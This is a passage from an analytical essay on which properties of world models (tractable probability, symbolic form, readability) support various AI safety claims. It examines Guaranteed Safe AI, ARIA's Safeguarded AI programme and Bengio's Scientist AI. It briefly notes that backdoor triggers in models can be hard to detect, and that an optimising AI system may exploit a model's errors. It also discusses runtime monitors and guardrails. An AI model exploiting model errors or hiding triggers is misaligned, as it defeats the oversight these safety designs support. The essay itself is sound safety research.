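*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A neural network detects both in the camera image, and a fixed rule turns its output into a decision. If training rewards only correct decisions, the network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so its test results look perfect. But if a new rule lets the car drive on in an emergency when no pedestrian is detected, the car will drive at a pedestrian whom the network has classified as a red light.

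Under the first rule, a proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true would have been valid but would not have protected anyone. Marconato and colleagues call this problem a reasoning shortcut. It is hard to detect unless people have labeled some images with the concepts themselves, which they usually haven't. Someone has to compare the variable with cases where people already know the answer, because the rule is correct and reading it won't reveal the problem.

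Another approach takes the concepts from a second model. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to connect human concepts to the internal quantities of an image classifier. The aim is to verify statements about the classifier in terms of those concepts. Any proof obtained this way depends on CLIP's concepts matching people's, so someone still has to check that they match.

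The people who confirm the meaning need to understand the specification and how its variables relate to measurements, but the specification alone can be too long for them to follow. Cordeiro and colleagues show that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines in the usual format for network verifiers. They describe newer languages, such as Vehicle and CAISAR, that express the same property in a page.

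### "Experts would notice a missing hazard"

A warehouse worker could notice that the handbook never mentions forklifts, so this claim doesn't need symbolic form. She would probably miss the same gap in the obscure program.

An expert might not need to read the program to find out that the model ignores forklifts. If the model accepts forklifts as an input, she could compare its predictions with and without one in the aisle. If it doesn't, a list of its inputs would reveal the omission. For some hazards, experts may need only a short, readable account of what the model covers, even if a neural network makes the predictions. They would need to read more to notice that a model includes forklifts and wet floors but leaves out a forklift's longer stopping distance on a wet floor.

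Whoever reads the model also has to know the plant, as with the old overflow pipe. Tractable probability is irrelevant here, because a model can give exact probabilities for everything it includes and still leave out the hazard.

### "A wrong part can be replaced on its own"

Suppose the company installs a new pump. The tank's table passes all three tests, but no part of it describes the pump alone. The probability that the level rises combines the effects of the pump, the rain and the drain, so the engineer has to estimate every row again. A model made of two neural networks, one for the pump and one for the pipes, might let her replace only the pump network, even though nobody can read either network. The claim therefore needs a model with separable parts, which none of the three meanings guarantees.

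The parts also need a stated interface. For example, a proof about the pipes may assume that the pump never delivers more than 10 litres a second. If the new pump delivers at most 9, that proof still holds and only the pump needs new evidence. If it can deliver 12, the pipes need a new proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses such interface contracts as a way to divide a large proof into smaller ones. For AI components that have no formal specification of their own, the paper cites methods that infer a division and its contracts automatically.

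Structural causal models, which have one equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes, seem well suited to replacement, but *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) adds theoretical extensions to make them more modular and to hide a part's inner workings behind an interface. Replacement is probably hardest when one network predicts the future, scores it and chooses the action. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations can make such functions fail together. Retraining the shared layers to correct one function would also change the others.

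### "The model conceals nothing"

Suppose the person writing the table knows that the level rises with probability 0.4 but enters 0.2. The table still returns exact probabilities, a proof tool can process it, and the engineer understands every entry, but she doesn't learn the true probability, which is the fact she most needs. Someone who honestly believed the probability was 0.2 would have written the same table, so examining the table alone can't reveal the deception. This claim therefore needs more than all three meanings together.

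Larger models also give a dishonest author more places to hide something. If Worden's multiplication table covered every pair of six-digit numbers, it would have about a trillion entries. If someone falsified one of them, 120 random tests would have about a one in eight billion chance of finding it. A program that checked every entry would find it, because multiplication has a definition that doesn't depend on the table. The pump has no such definition, so only measurements can show that 0.2 is false. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a hidden trigger planted in an AI model can be cryptographically hard to detect.

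Reviewers should ask for narrower claims that someone can support. For example, a proof might show that no sensor reading in a given range changes the prediction by more than 0.01. A second team that has never seen the model could estimate the same probabilities from its own measurements, which would show that the 0.2 is false.

### "Operators will notice if the world departs from the model"

If the tank model gives the water level a 0.2 probability of rising each hour, the probability of eight or more rises in ten hours is about one in 13,000. An operator who sees eight rises therefore has good reason to doubt the model. To calculate this, she needs the probability of her observations under the model, or enough simulated logs to estimate it. She can detect some departures from the model without probabilities. For example, the model never lets the water rise by two levels in an hour, so an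 alarm for a rise of two would be enough.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an automated check that raises an alarm whenever the model gives an observation a low density can fail even if the density is exactly right, because densities depend on how we record the data. Suppose a gauge gives a reading x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A reading of 0.05 has a density of 0.1, which is a twentieth of the highest value and looks suspicious. If the software stores x<sup>2</sup> instead, every value has density 1 and no reading stands out, although the records contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a similar change of scale exists for a very wide class of distributions. They recommend that developers state their prior knowledge of what counts as an anomaly.

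The probability of an event doesn't have this problem, because "eight or more rises in ten hours" is equally improbable in any units. But someone has to choose the event, and people who understand the model and the plant are more likely to choose well. Automated checks involve a similar choice. *BayesFlow 2* describes a check that compares real and simulated data through learned summaries. Such a check can miss a difference that the summaries leave out.

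Noticing a departure is useful only if there is time to respond. In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors that check the world model's assumptions while the car drives, and a backup system that takes over if those assumptions fail. The backup has a smaller safety specification and its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings.

### The eight claims in one table

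| Claim | Needed | Helpful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model, harm has probability at most p | Upper bound on an event probability; samples can suffice | Tractable probability, symbolic form | Human readability |
| The evidence favours this theory over its rivals | Probability of the data under each theory, up to a common factor | Symbolic form | Human readability |
| The proof covers every case in the model | Defined mathematical meaning | Named variables; tractable probability if the proof is about a probability | Human readability |
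| The specification refers to what people care about | Named variables and people who can confirm their meaning | Defined mathematical meaning | Tractable probability |
| Experts would notice a missing hazard | Human readability and knowledge of the plant | Symbolic form | Tractable probability |
| A wrong part can be replaced on its own | Separable parts with stated interfaces | Symbolic form, human readability | Tractable probability |
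| The model conceals nothing | More than all three meanings together | All three, for narrower claims | None |
| Operators will notice if the world departs from the model | Usually the probability of observations; range checks for some departures | Human readability, for choosing what to watch | Symbolic form |

### Safety cases that combine claims

One could object that real safety cases seldom make these claims separately. For example, the BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument, a template from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, covers technical and sociotechnical questions in a single case for the whole system, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. A regulator might likewise ask for a proof that the probability of harm is below p in a model that experts have examined for missing hazards. That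 request seems to need a model that is explicit in all three senses.

Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose such a model in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*. It combines symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal links. They intend it to support hazard analysis, verification and monitoring during operation, though their examples from autonomous driving concentrate on analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements.

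However, the regulator's request doesn't require a single component to have every property. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns a list of readable rules and uses a neural network to select one for each input. For the proof, each rule gets a yes-or-no variable that records whether the network selected it, and the proof must hold for every possible selection. Experts can read the rules without understanding the network.

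This method gives a looser bound. Suppose a network chooses between a dry-weather table for the tank, with a rise probability of 0.2, and a wet-weather table, with 0.4. A proof that allows for either choice gives a bound of 0.256 on the probability of overflow within three hours, even if the network correctly chooses the dry-weather table nearly every time and the real figure is close to 0.08. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in a similar way. The world model would list things people might do, and the verifier would check the specification for each one. This keeps the model readable, but it may be hard to make an AI system useful if it has to be safe whatever people do.

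Combining components can also lead to overconfidence. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. But if they share a camera, a dirty lens may blind both, and they could both miss the same pedestrian in close to one in 100 cases.

### Tying an unread component to a readable one

Suppose experts approve the tank's table but the deployed system uses a neural network. Their approval supports a claim about the network only if someone shows that the network agrees closely enough with the table. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a property called ε-equivalence, in which two networks' outputs differ by at most ε for the same input.

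For the tank, a useful version is that, from every level, the two models' probabilities for any set of next levels differ by at most ε. We can then imagine running the models side by side, with their random choices linked so that they take the same step as often as possible. If they are at the same level, they take the same next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore stay together for n hours with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, and for any event within those hours,

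P<sub>network</sub>(event) ≤ P<sub>table</sub>(event) + 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If ε is 0.001, the addition is 0.003 for three hours, so the table's 0.08 becomes at most 0.083 for the network. The addition grows to 0.024 for a day and 0.155 for a week. For a year it is almost 1, which makes the bound useless. For the small network that matches the table to six decimal places, the addition is only about 0.01 even for a year.

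Alternatively, the readable model can allow everything the network might do and more. A table that gives the rise probability as "between 0.19 and 0.21" is such a model if the network always stays within that range. Any upper bound that holds for everything the table allows also holds for the network, with nothing added. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of simplified model a sound abstraction.

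If a program estimates the level from a camera image before the network receives it, either link has to cover that program too. Comparing two large networks also needs special tools, because the standard specification format that Cordeiro and colleagues examined can refer to only one network at a time.

### Evidence for faithfulness

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula to the gap between the world model and the world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Here, though, ε has to come from observations.

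Testing the model against logs is easiest if the model only lists which moves are possible, because a single unlisted move shows that it is wrong. After 3,000 hours without such a move, an engineer can be 95% confident that ε, the chance of one in any given hour, is below 0.001. The model then has a probability of at least 0.976 of holding for the next day. To reach 0.99 for a plan of 1,000 steps, she would need about 300,000 steps without an unlisted move. If the model gives probabilities, she needs longer logs to detect an error, because a move can occur once whether its probability is 0.2 or 0.4.

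Both calculations assume that future conditions will resemble past ones, but the AI system may change those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once people are used to self-driving cars, they may start to drive more aggressively around them. A million safe miles driven before that change would then be weaker evidence.

Logs can also be misleading if they don't show what happens when the AI system makes a different choice. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose operators use the pump's high setting only in dry weather. The log shows few rises at that setting, and a model fitted to the log can match it perfectly. An AI system that relies on the model may choose the high setting during a storm and flood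 the street. To learn the setting's effect safely, the engineer could try both settings on randomly chosen days while the tank is nearly empty.

Zou also notes that learned world models often leave out the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety claim depends. If engineers tested a vehicle only in good visibility, someone has to record that limit, and the vehicle has to check while driving that visibility and sensor confidence are still good enough. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, trace the gaps in such safety arguments to several kinds of uncertainty. They propose additions to conventional safety methods, but expect these to close the gaps only partly.

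Different parts of a safety case may also define the same limit differently, and Zou expects this problem to grow as systems adapt and rely more on data. For example, the engineers who tested the tank model may have had data only for rainfall up to 20 millimetres an hour, while the team that built the alarm set it to go off at 30. At 25 millimetres an hour, the system would run outside the tested range with no warning, although each team could show that its own component worked as designed.

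## Applying the checks to Guaranteed Safe AI

In their paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making a world model on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Some levels depend on where a model came from, others on its form, on who has read it, or on whether it matches the world, so the scale does not simply run from less explicit models to more explicit ones.

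### The six levels

Level 0 has no world model, so the three tests don't apply. The developer's assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the way the AI system is built.

At Level 1, the developer trains a black-box simulator. Humans can't read such a model, and it may or may not return probabilities. Both the sealed sampler of the water tank and a large neural network that returns exact probabilities for the next hour would qualify.

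At Level 2, a machine learning system produces a distribution over causal models, giving a weight to each of many rival theories. The developer tests whether the distribution gives enough credence to particular models that people have made, for example in the scientific literature. This level adds symbolic form, because each theory is a causal model. The test also needs a tractable probability for a theory, rather than for an event. If the developer can only draw theories at random, a theory with a credence of one in a million will probably not appear even in 100,000 draws.

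Passing this test can still leave the probability of an overflow very uncertain. Suppose the learned distribution gives a credence of 0.3 to each of the engineer's two pump theories and the remaining 0.4 to theories nobody has written down. The engineer's theories contribute 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.256 ≈ 0.101 to the average probability of an overflow within three hours. The unwritten theories could contribute anything from 0 to 0.4, so the average could be anywhere from 0.101 to 0.501.

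At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. A model can move from Level 2 to Level 3 without any change to its text or probabilities, because the only difference is that people have examined it. The definition doesn't specify which experts, how long they should have or what share of the faults they should be able to find. If an expert needs an hour per theory, auditing a distribution over 10,000 theories would take one person more than five working years.

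Level 4, the only level defined by faithfulness, requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. The model must have a defined mathematical meaning, but people don't have to be able to read it. The long obscure program would qualify for Level 4 if someone proved that it was a sound abstraction, although no engineer could audit it for Level 3.

Physics also leaves some questions open. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, the laws of physics allow a tank to have an old overflow pipe at level 2 or not, so someone has to inspect the tank to find out.

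Level 5 again has no world model, and the safety specification must hold in every possible world. A proof that the pump controller never requests more than 10 litres a second can meet this standard because it concerns only the controller's output, but no proof can show that the street never floods, because in some possible worlds it rains hard enough to flood it whatever the pump does.

| Level | Defining feature | What the step adds |
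|---|---|---|
| 0 | No world model | Nothing to check |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A model that may fail all three tests |
| 2 | Learned distribution over causal models, tested by its credence in human-made ones | Symbolic form; tractable probability of a theory |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Human readability |
| 4 | Proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physics | Faithfulness to physical laws |
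| 5 | No world model; the specification holds in every possible world | Independence from any model |

One system can combine levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors, for example, and something weaker for the system's dealings with people.

### Where hand-built models belong

Dalrymple and colleagues write that building a model by hand would put it on "Level 4 or 5". Their examples include models used for aircraft controllers, as well as epidemic and particle physics simulators. This seems to conflict with their definitions. A hand-built model can't be at Level 5, where there is no world model, and writing a model by hand doesn't produce the proof from physics that Level 4 requires. For example, CovidSim was written by hand, but nobody could derive its assumptions about social contacts from physics. Under the definitions as worded, a hand-built causal model would reach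 Level 3 once experts had audited it.

If a language model writes the world model as a program, the paper places it at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The tank's table would be at Level 4 or 5 if the engineer wrote it, but if a language model wrote the same table, it would start at Level 2 and move to Level 3 after an audit. Both copies would give the same probabilities, support the same proofs and be equally wrong if the valve stuck.

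Dalrymple and colleagues rank hand-built models so highly because they think building a model by hand probably gives the best understanding of its assumptions and of where it applies. That is plausible for the people who write the model, since they know why they chose each number. Other readers may not learn those reasons, as Ferguson's undocumented code shows. The ranking is also little help in the hardest cases, because Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could build accurate enough models by hand for AI systems that interact with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

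### Where the meaning may change

Early in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues write that we must be able to trust the world model's correctness, "which means that it ideally should be interpretable and understandable". This sentence moves from faithfulness to human readability, which is a different property. Reading a model can help people find its mistakes, but the people who estimated apartment prices could predict a simple model's output and still followed its worst error. Logs can also give people some reason to trust a model that nobody has read. The word "ideally" allows for this, and the paper later requires only that people be able to audit the relevant parts of the model or monitor them while the system runs.

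The second passage concerns probabilistic programs, which are programs that include random choices. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that programs written by a language model may be "interpretable by default" if the model learned from human-written code or if developers push it towards code that translates easily to and from ordinary language. A program has symbolic form by default, but whether people can follow it depends on its length and the reader. Learning from human code is weak evidence of readability, because people also write code that others can't follow. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that such programs would be faithful, and they name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

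*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes making learned theories "human-inspectable", for example by favouring theories that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. This tests whether the translation preserves information, but a translation can do that without helping a reader understand the theory. A language model could describe the long obscure program line by line in English, and another could rebuild it perfectly from the description. A translation that passes can also mislead. The line `level = round(reading)` becomes "round the reading to the nearest whole number", which translates back into the same line of Python. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, and the English would mislead the engineer about this just as the code did.

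Inspection is supposed to reduce the risks of too little training or too few samples when a neural network estimates the posterior. A reader may well spot an absurd theory, but reading the theories doesn't show whether their weights are right. For the ten-hour log, the two pump theories had nearly equal weights, and the average overflow probability was 0.171. If a poorly trained network gave weights of 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the average would be 0.089, and the pump setting would meet a limit of 0.1. Both theories would look as reasonable as before. The engineer can recalculate the weights of two theories herself, but developers would use a network because there are too many theories to calculate the weights directly.

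The word "explicit" appears in the paper's reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is true of the tank's table, where anyone can see the assumption that the level rises with probability 0.2. A black-box simulator at Level 1 may contain the same assumption without it being written down anywhere. The reply therefore works for models with readable assumptions, but the paper's definition of a world model also covers models whose assumptions can't be read.

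### What people don't have to read

The proposal doesn't need every part to be readable, so these passages matter less than they otherwise would. The AI system can remain uninterpretable as long as the verifier shows that its output meets the specification. People don't have to follow the proof either. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a separate scale, whose top level requires a proof short enough for people to read. But they say the level below is sufficient for formal proofs, because people can instead read the proof checker, which may be just a few hundred lines of code.

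Dalrymple and colleagues want people to read the world model instead of the AI system because the model can be simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so they are easier to understand and check. The researchers say that whether this holds elsewhere is an empirical question. It seems less likely to hold for an AI system that advises people, because its environment includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues think a model of human behaviour may have to give up either interpretability or accuracy, and point out that a highly accurate one would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They therefore suggest that the model should only list what people might do.

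Part of the safety specification may also be a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a specification written in logic, with uninterpreted networks linking human concepts to physical states, above one that people write by hand for a few simple properties. The higher-ranked specification can cover more of what people care about, but its `flood` variable may fail to track real floods, just as the car's `pedestrian` variable may fail to track real pedestrians.

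### Must the model be as capable as the AI system?

Some critics think that almost all the difficulty lies in finding out whether a theory predicts harm. If a network only predicts what a camera will record, someone has to find out which of its internal quantities, if any, represent a flood. Defenders agree that this would be hard, but they suggest training a network to predict the variables in the definition of harm directly. This would meet the need for named variables, because anyone could see whether the network predicted a flood, even though nobody could read the network itself. However, the training requires correct examples, which people may not be able to provide for many kinds of harm.

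Critics also object that predicting harm may require predicting nearly everything else, because so many things can affect whether harm occurs, and that the world model would then have to be about as capable as the AI system it is supposed to check. Defenders reply that the model only has to predict how the system's possible outputs would affect the variables in the specification. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without modelling its users. For an AI system that designs drugs, a detailed model of the human body might be enough, although no adequate one exists yet. These examples support the approach more strongly for specifications that involve only a small part of the world than for broad ones such as "cause no serious harm".

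Dalrymple and colleagues add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to create accurate world models. This argument shows at most that an AI system could contain an accurate model, not that anyone could write that model in symbolic form or that people could read it.

Defenders also think that a model nobody can read would still be useful. In their example, a neural network learns the rules of chess from data, and testers estimate how often it gets them wrong. A verifier then proves that, under the rules the network learned, a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Human opponents looking for weaknesses might miss a strategy that beats the program, whereas the proof covers every strategy in the model. But the proof also relies on the network in every position it covers. If the network is wrong about one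 position in 1,000 and the proof covers a million typical positions, the network is wrong about roughly 1,000 of them.

### Where the error rate comes from

To allow for such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues use the formula (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> from the previous section, where ε limits the model's probability of being wrong at each step and n is the number of steps. For ε = 0.001, it gives:

| Steps | Lower bound on the probability of meeting the specification |
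|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

If each step is an hour, the guarantee falls to 0.368 in about six weeks. The system may be much safer than that, since many of the model's errors would be harmless, but the formula doesn't account for this.

The formula is valid only if ε limits the probability of an error at the next step given that there has been none so far. An error probability of 0.001 in each hour is not enough, because it is compatible with very different probabilities of an error-free run. If every run of 1,000 hours contains exactly one error, equally likely to come in any hour, then no run is free of errors. If instead the only doubt is whether the old overflow pipe exists, and the engineer gives this a probability of 0.001, then the model is right about the pipe in every hour or in none, so it is right for all 1,000 hours with probability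 0.999.

The paper offers the formula as a very simple example and doesn't explain how to find ε. Logs can provide an estimate, but, as with the pump's high setting, they may not cover the AI system's choices. Suppose the model is wrong about one in 1,000 combinations of water level and pump setting. An operator who chose combinations at random would meet an error about once in 1,000 hours. An AI system that searches for the setting with the best predicted result may favour the cases where the model overestimates the result, and could then meet an error almost every hour. The engineer therefore needs a value of ε for the actions this system will choose, and she can't get it from a log made before the system existed.

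Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. With ε = 0.001, a ten-hour deployment has a bound of 0.990. But a hundred such deployments in a row bring the overall bound back to 0.368 if each verification uses an unchanged model. Shorter periods help if someone uses the breaks to compare the model with new data and correct it.

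### What ARIA asked of its language and its reviewers

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, backed by £59 million, set out to build tools for this approach. In the original thesis, Dalrymple planned for a readable modelling language and for people to review every change to the models and specifications. He also warned that even in a fully transparent model, bias in the parameters and structure can be hard to notice.

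The call for proposals that Dalrymple's programme published in April 2024 lists what this language should ideally be able to express. The list includes differential equations, Markov processes and causal models, but also large language models and diffusion-type (score-based) generators. The language should also be able to handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. The requirement that people can understand the language therefore doesn't guarantee that they can understand every model written in it, just as knowing the rules of arithmetic doesn't enable someone to follow 100 million multiplications.

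The same call prioritises short descriptions over fast computation. This favours symbolic form over tractable probability, since a short description can define probabilities that take very long to calculate. The call also asks for models that can describe a whole class of probability distributions, so that a safety bound must hold for every member. The programme expected the mathematics to be unfamiliar and invited people who make educational videos and tutorials to help explain it to engineers and scientists.

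In February 2025, Dalrymple's programme offered £14.2 million for the software behind the language and for interfaces to help experts audit and edit models, review proven guarantees and look through sample courses of events. ARIA planned to have other teams in the programme review the interfaces for relevance, usefulness and performance. These reviews can show that experts like an interface, but not how many faults in a model they find when using it. Planting faults in the models and counting how many the experts find would measure that directly.

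In April 2025, a further funding call from Dalrymple's programme offered £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning work. The call required world models that humans could audit, that agreed with current science and that predicted the effects of interventions, which are requirements for readability and faithfulness. Because exact probabilistic reasoning might be intractable, it allowed neural networks to approximate that reasoning, with guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. A model could therefore satisfy the call without returning a probability usable in a strict bound.

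ARIA never awarded that grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. The programme would instead broaden its tools to cover areas such as software and hardware verification. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

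Nora Ammann, by then the programme director, published a new version of Dalrymple's thesis in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. ARIA's description of the funded projects refers to a language for "teams of humans – and, later, AI systems", but Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the tools. The software would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so that many agents could work on them at once. People could still view them as text or diagrams, but if the software displayed a model wrongly, reviewers might approve something different from what the verifier uses. Invisible characters that reorder source code on a screen can mislead reviewers in the same way.

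In the new thesis, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to concentrate their auditing there. The interface would help by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She hopes a small team could then oversee a much larger number of AI agents. The thesis doesn't repeat the plan for people to review every change.

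How much reading this saves depends on the application. For a firewall, the assumptions may be fairly short, such as what an attacker can do and how the hardware behaves. AI agents can write the long proofs, which nobody needs to read. The tank's table consists almost entirely of assumptions, because every probability in it is a claim about the plant. Most of the 940 inputs to CovidSim are assumptions too. Epidemiology and climate modelling are still among the applications in the new thesis, which suggests that the aim there may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. A consistent epidemic model can still contain the wrong latent period, so people would have to compare that number with data from patients.

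## Applying the checks to Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' actions when they seem too likely to cause harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that divides the work between two neural networks and has a learned distribution over causal theories, which Dalrymple and colleagues would place at Level 2.

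### Two networks

One network generates theories that could explain the observations. Each theory consists of statements in ordinary or formal language, linked by cause and effect. The network should generate theories in proportion to their posterior weights. A theory's prior halves with every extra bit in its description, so if two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 as much weight.

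The other network, the inference machine, receives a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. A perfect inference machine would return 0.171 for the probability that the tank overflows within three hours, which is the average over the two pump theories after the ten-hour log. When there are too many theories to list, the inference machine would learn from examples the theories generate, so that it can answer quickly later.

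Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go to explain the division. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. They expect theories of the world to be similarly small compared with the network that answers questions about it. They acknowledge that researchers have so far generated theories this way only in particular domains, where the descriptions are short.

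| Part | Tractable probability | Symbolic form | Human readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated theory | Depends on the theory | Yes, if written in a formal language | Expected |
| Theory generator | Relative weight of two theories, if their likelihoods are computable | No | No |
| Inference machine | An estimate for any event | Only its questions and answers have names | No |

The inference machine does well on the first check because it gives event probabilities directly, without summing over courses of events. Its answer is only an estimate, but the engineer can test it by drawing 100 theories from the generator, calculating the overflow probability under each and averaging the results. For the two pump theories, this average would usually be within 0.02 of 0.171. If the inference machine returned 0.09, she would know something was wrong.

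This test can't reveal a theory that the generator has missed. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest including all existing scientific theories among the candidates, which at least prevents the system from overlooking what people already know.

The weights also depend on the inference machine, which estimates the probability a theory gives to the data when that probability is intractable. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to be too low for theories whose consequences are hard to work out. The system would then prefer chemists' approximations over full quantum physics for large molecules, which is sensible for prediction. But suppose the true theory of the pump involves complicated wear and should have a weight of 0.5. If the inference machine underestimates its likelihood by a factor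 of ten, the theory's weight drops to 0.09.

### Why short theories might be readable

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because the prior favours short descriptions, and limited computation favours theories that are easy to use. Scientists have similar preferences and usually end up with concise causal mechanisms that people can follow. A short description also tends to split a complicated system into many simple mechanisms, each with a few variables.

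The comparison with science is weaker than it looks. Scientists can publish only theories they managed to write down, and mostly ones they understood. The readability of successful scientific theories is therefore little evidence that theories from a generator without that limitation would be readable too.

Short descriptions can also leave out what readers need. If each character takes eight bits, shortening the variable name `level` to `v` saves 32 bits and makes the theory about 4 billion times more probable under the prior. The two versions make identical predictions, so no data would offset this difference. A language that gives common words short codes would reduce the problem. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

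With enough data, a much longer theory can also win if it fits better. The 43 adjustable numbers in the tank's small neural network take 1,376 bits if each has 32. If a network of that size gives each observation a probability 1% higher than a short rule does, the better fit outweighs the extra length after about 96,000 observations. After a billion observations, it would outweigh the length of about 450,000 such numbers. Bengio and colleagues allow a theory to contain complex numerical formulas or even a learned predictor, which they describe as a last resort because a more compact theory would win if it fitted equally well. Such a compact theory probably exists for some subjects but not for others.

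Even a short theory with well-chosen names may be hard to use. Someone who understands every rule of Go can't tell from a position who would win with perfect play. They might notice a missing rule, but they would fail the part of the readability test that requires predictions.

The inference machine is supposed to fill this gap, but Bengio and colleagues say its direct answers will generally remain uninterpretable. They compare the machine to a physicist who can state the laws of flowing water but relies on intuition to judge where a splash will land. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations of an answer, but the engineer may still be unable to tell, after reading both pump theories, whether the answer she received follows from them.

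### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases the design on a single Predictor. The paper gives requirements and proofs but doesn't report on a trained system.

The Predictor works with true-or-false variables, each named by a statement in natural language, mathematics or code. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" can name a variable, and so can "Yoshua uttered Hello!", but "Hello!" alone can't because it is neither true nor false. Given a condition x and a statement y, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) after n records of data.

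Causal theories are still part of the mathematics. Each is a program that gives every variable an equation in terms of its causes. Together they define the posterior that the Predictor should approximate, but the system doesn't have to write any of them out. The Predictor itself now predicts what would happen if the system gave a certain output. It returns probabilities with a manageable amount of computation, and its questions have names, but it is a neural network inside. Someone who says that Scientist AI has a world model made of causal programs is therefore describing what the Predictor is meant to approximate.

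Bengio and colleagues also accept that the Predictor's answers will never be perfectly consistent. The Predictor might give a probability of 0.09 for an overflow within two hours and 0.08 for one within three, even though any overflow within two hours is also within three. An auditor can look for such contradictions without examining the inside of the network.

A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question. For the tank, it could propose "the pump raises the level in 40% of hours". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.516, and gives an overflow 0.256 if it is true and 0.08 if it is false, the answer is

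0.516 × 0.256 + 0.484 × 0.08 = 0.171.

When there are many statements, the system would sample which of them are true and average the results. A perfectly consistent Predictor would give the same answer whichever statements the Explainer chose. An imperfect one may do better with relevant statements, much as a proof sketch can help a mathematician judge a conjecture. The system can return the statements along with the answer.

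### Three questions about a statement

An engineer who sees "the pump raises the level in 40% of hours: 0.516" can ask what the sentence means, what the network treats it as meaning, and why the network gave it that probability. Reading the sentence is enough to answer the first question.

The meaning the network gives a statement is harder to establish. Suppose the Predictor treats "the tank overflows" as "the sensor reads level 3". The two agree until the sensor fails or water escapes through the old overflow pipe. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning should usually fit the data less well, because the same statement has to help explain measurements, paraphrases, translations and the claims of many different people. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking that paraphrases get the same probability and that contradictory statements don't both get high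 probabilities.

A consistent misreading could pass these tests. If the Predictor treats every sentence about overflows as a sentence about the sensor, it will give "the tank overflows" and "water spills from the tank" the same probability. The tester needs a case where the sensor was wrong and someone knows what happened to expose the error.

The Explainer's statements partly explain an answer's probability. They show how 0.171 follows from 0.516, 0.256 and 0.08, but these three numbers come from the neural network. The engineer can ask about 0.516 and get more statements with more probabilities, until she reaches numbers that the network gives without explanation. She could calculate 0.516 herself from this tank's log, but she couldn't do the same for most questions.

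### What the model represents and what people would say

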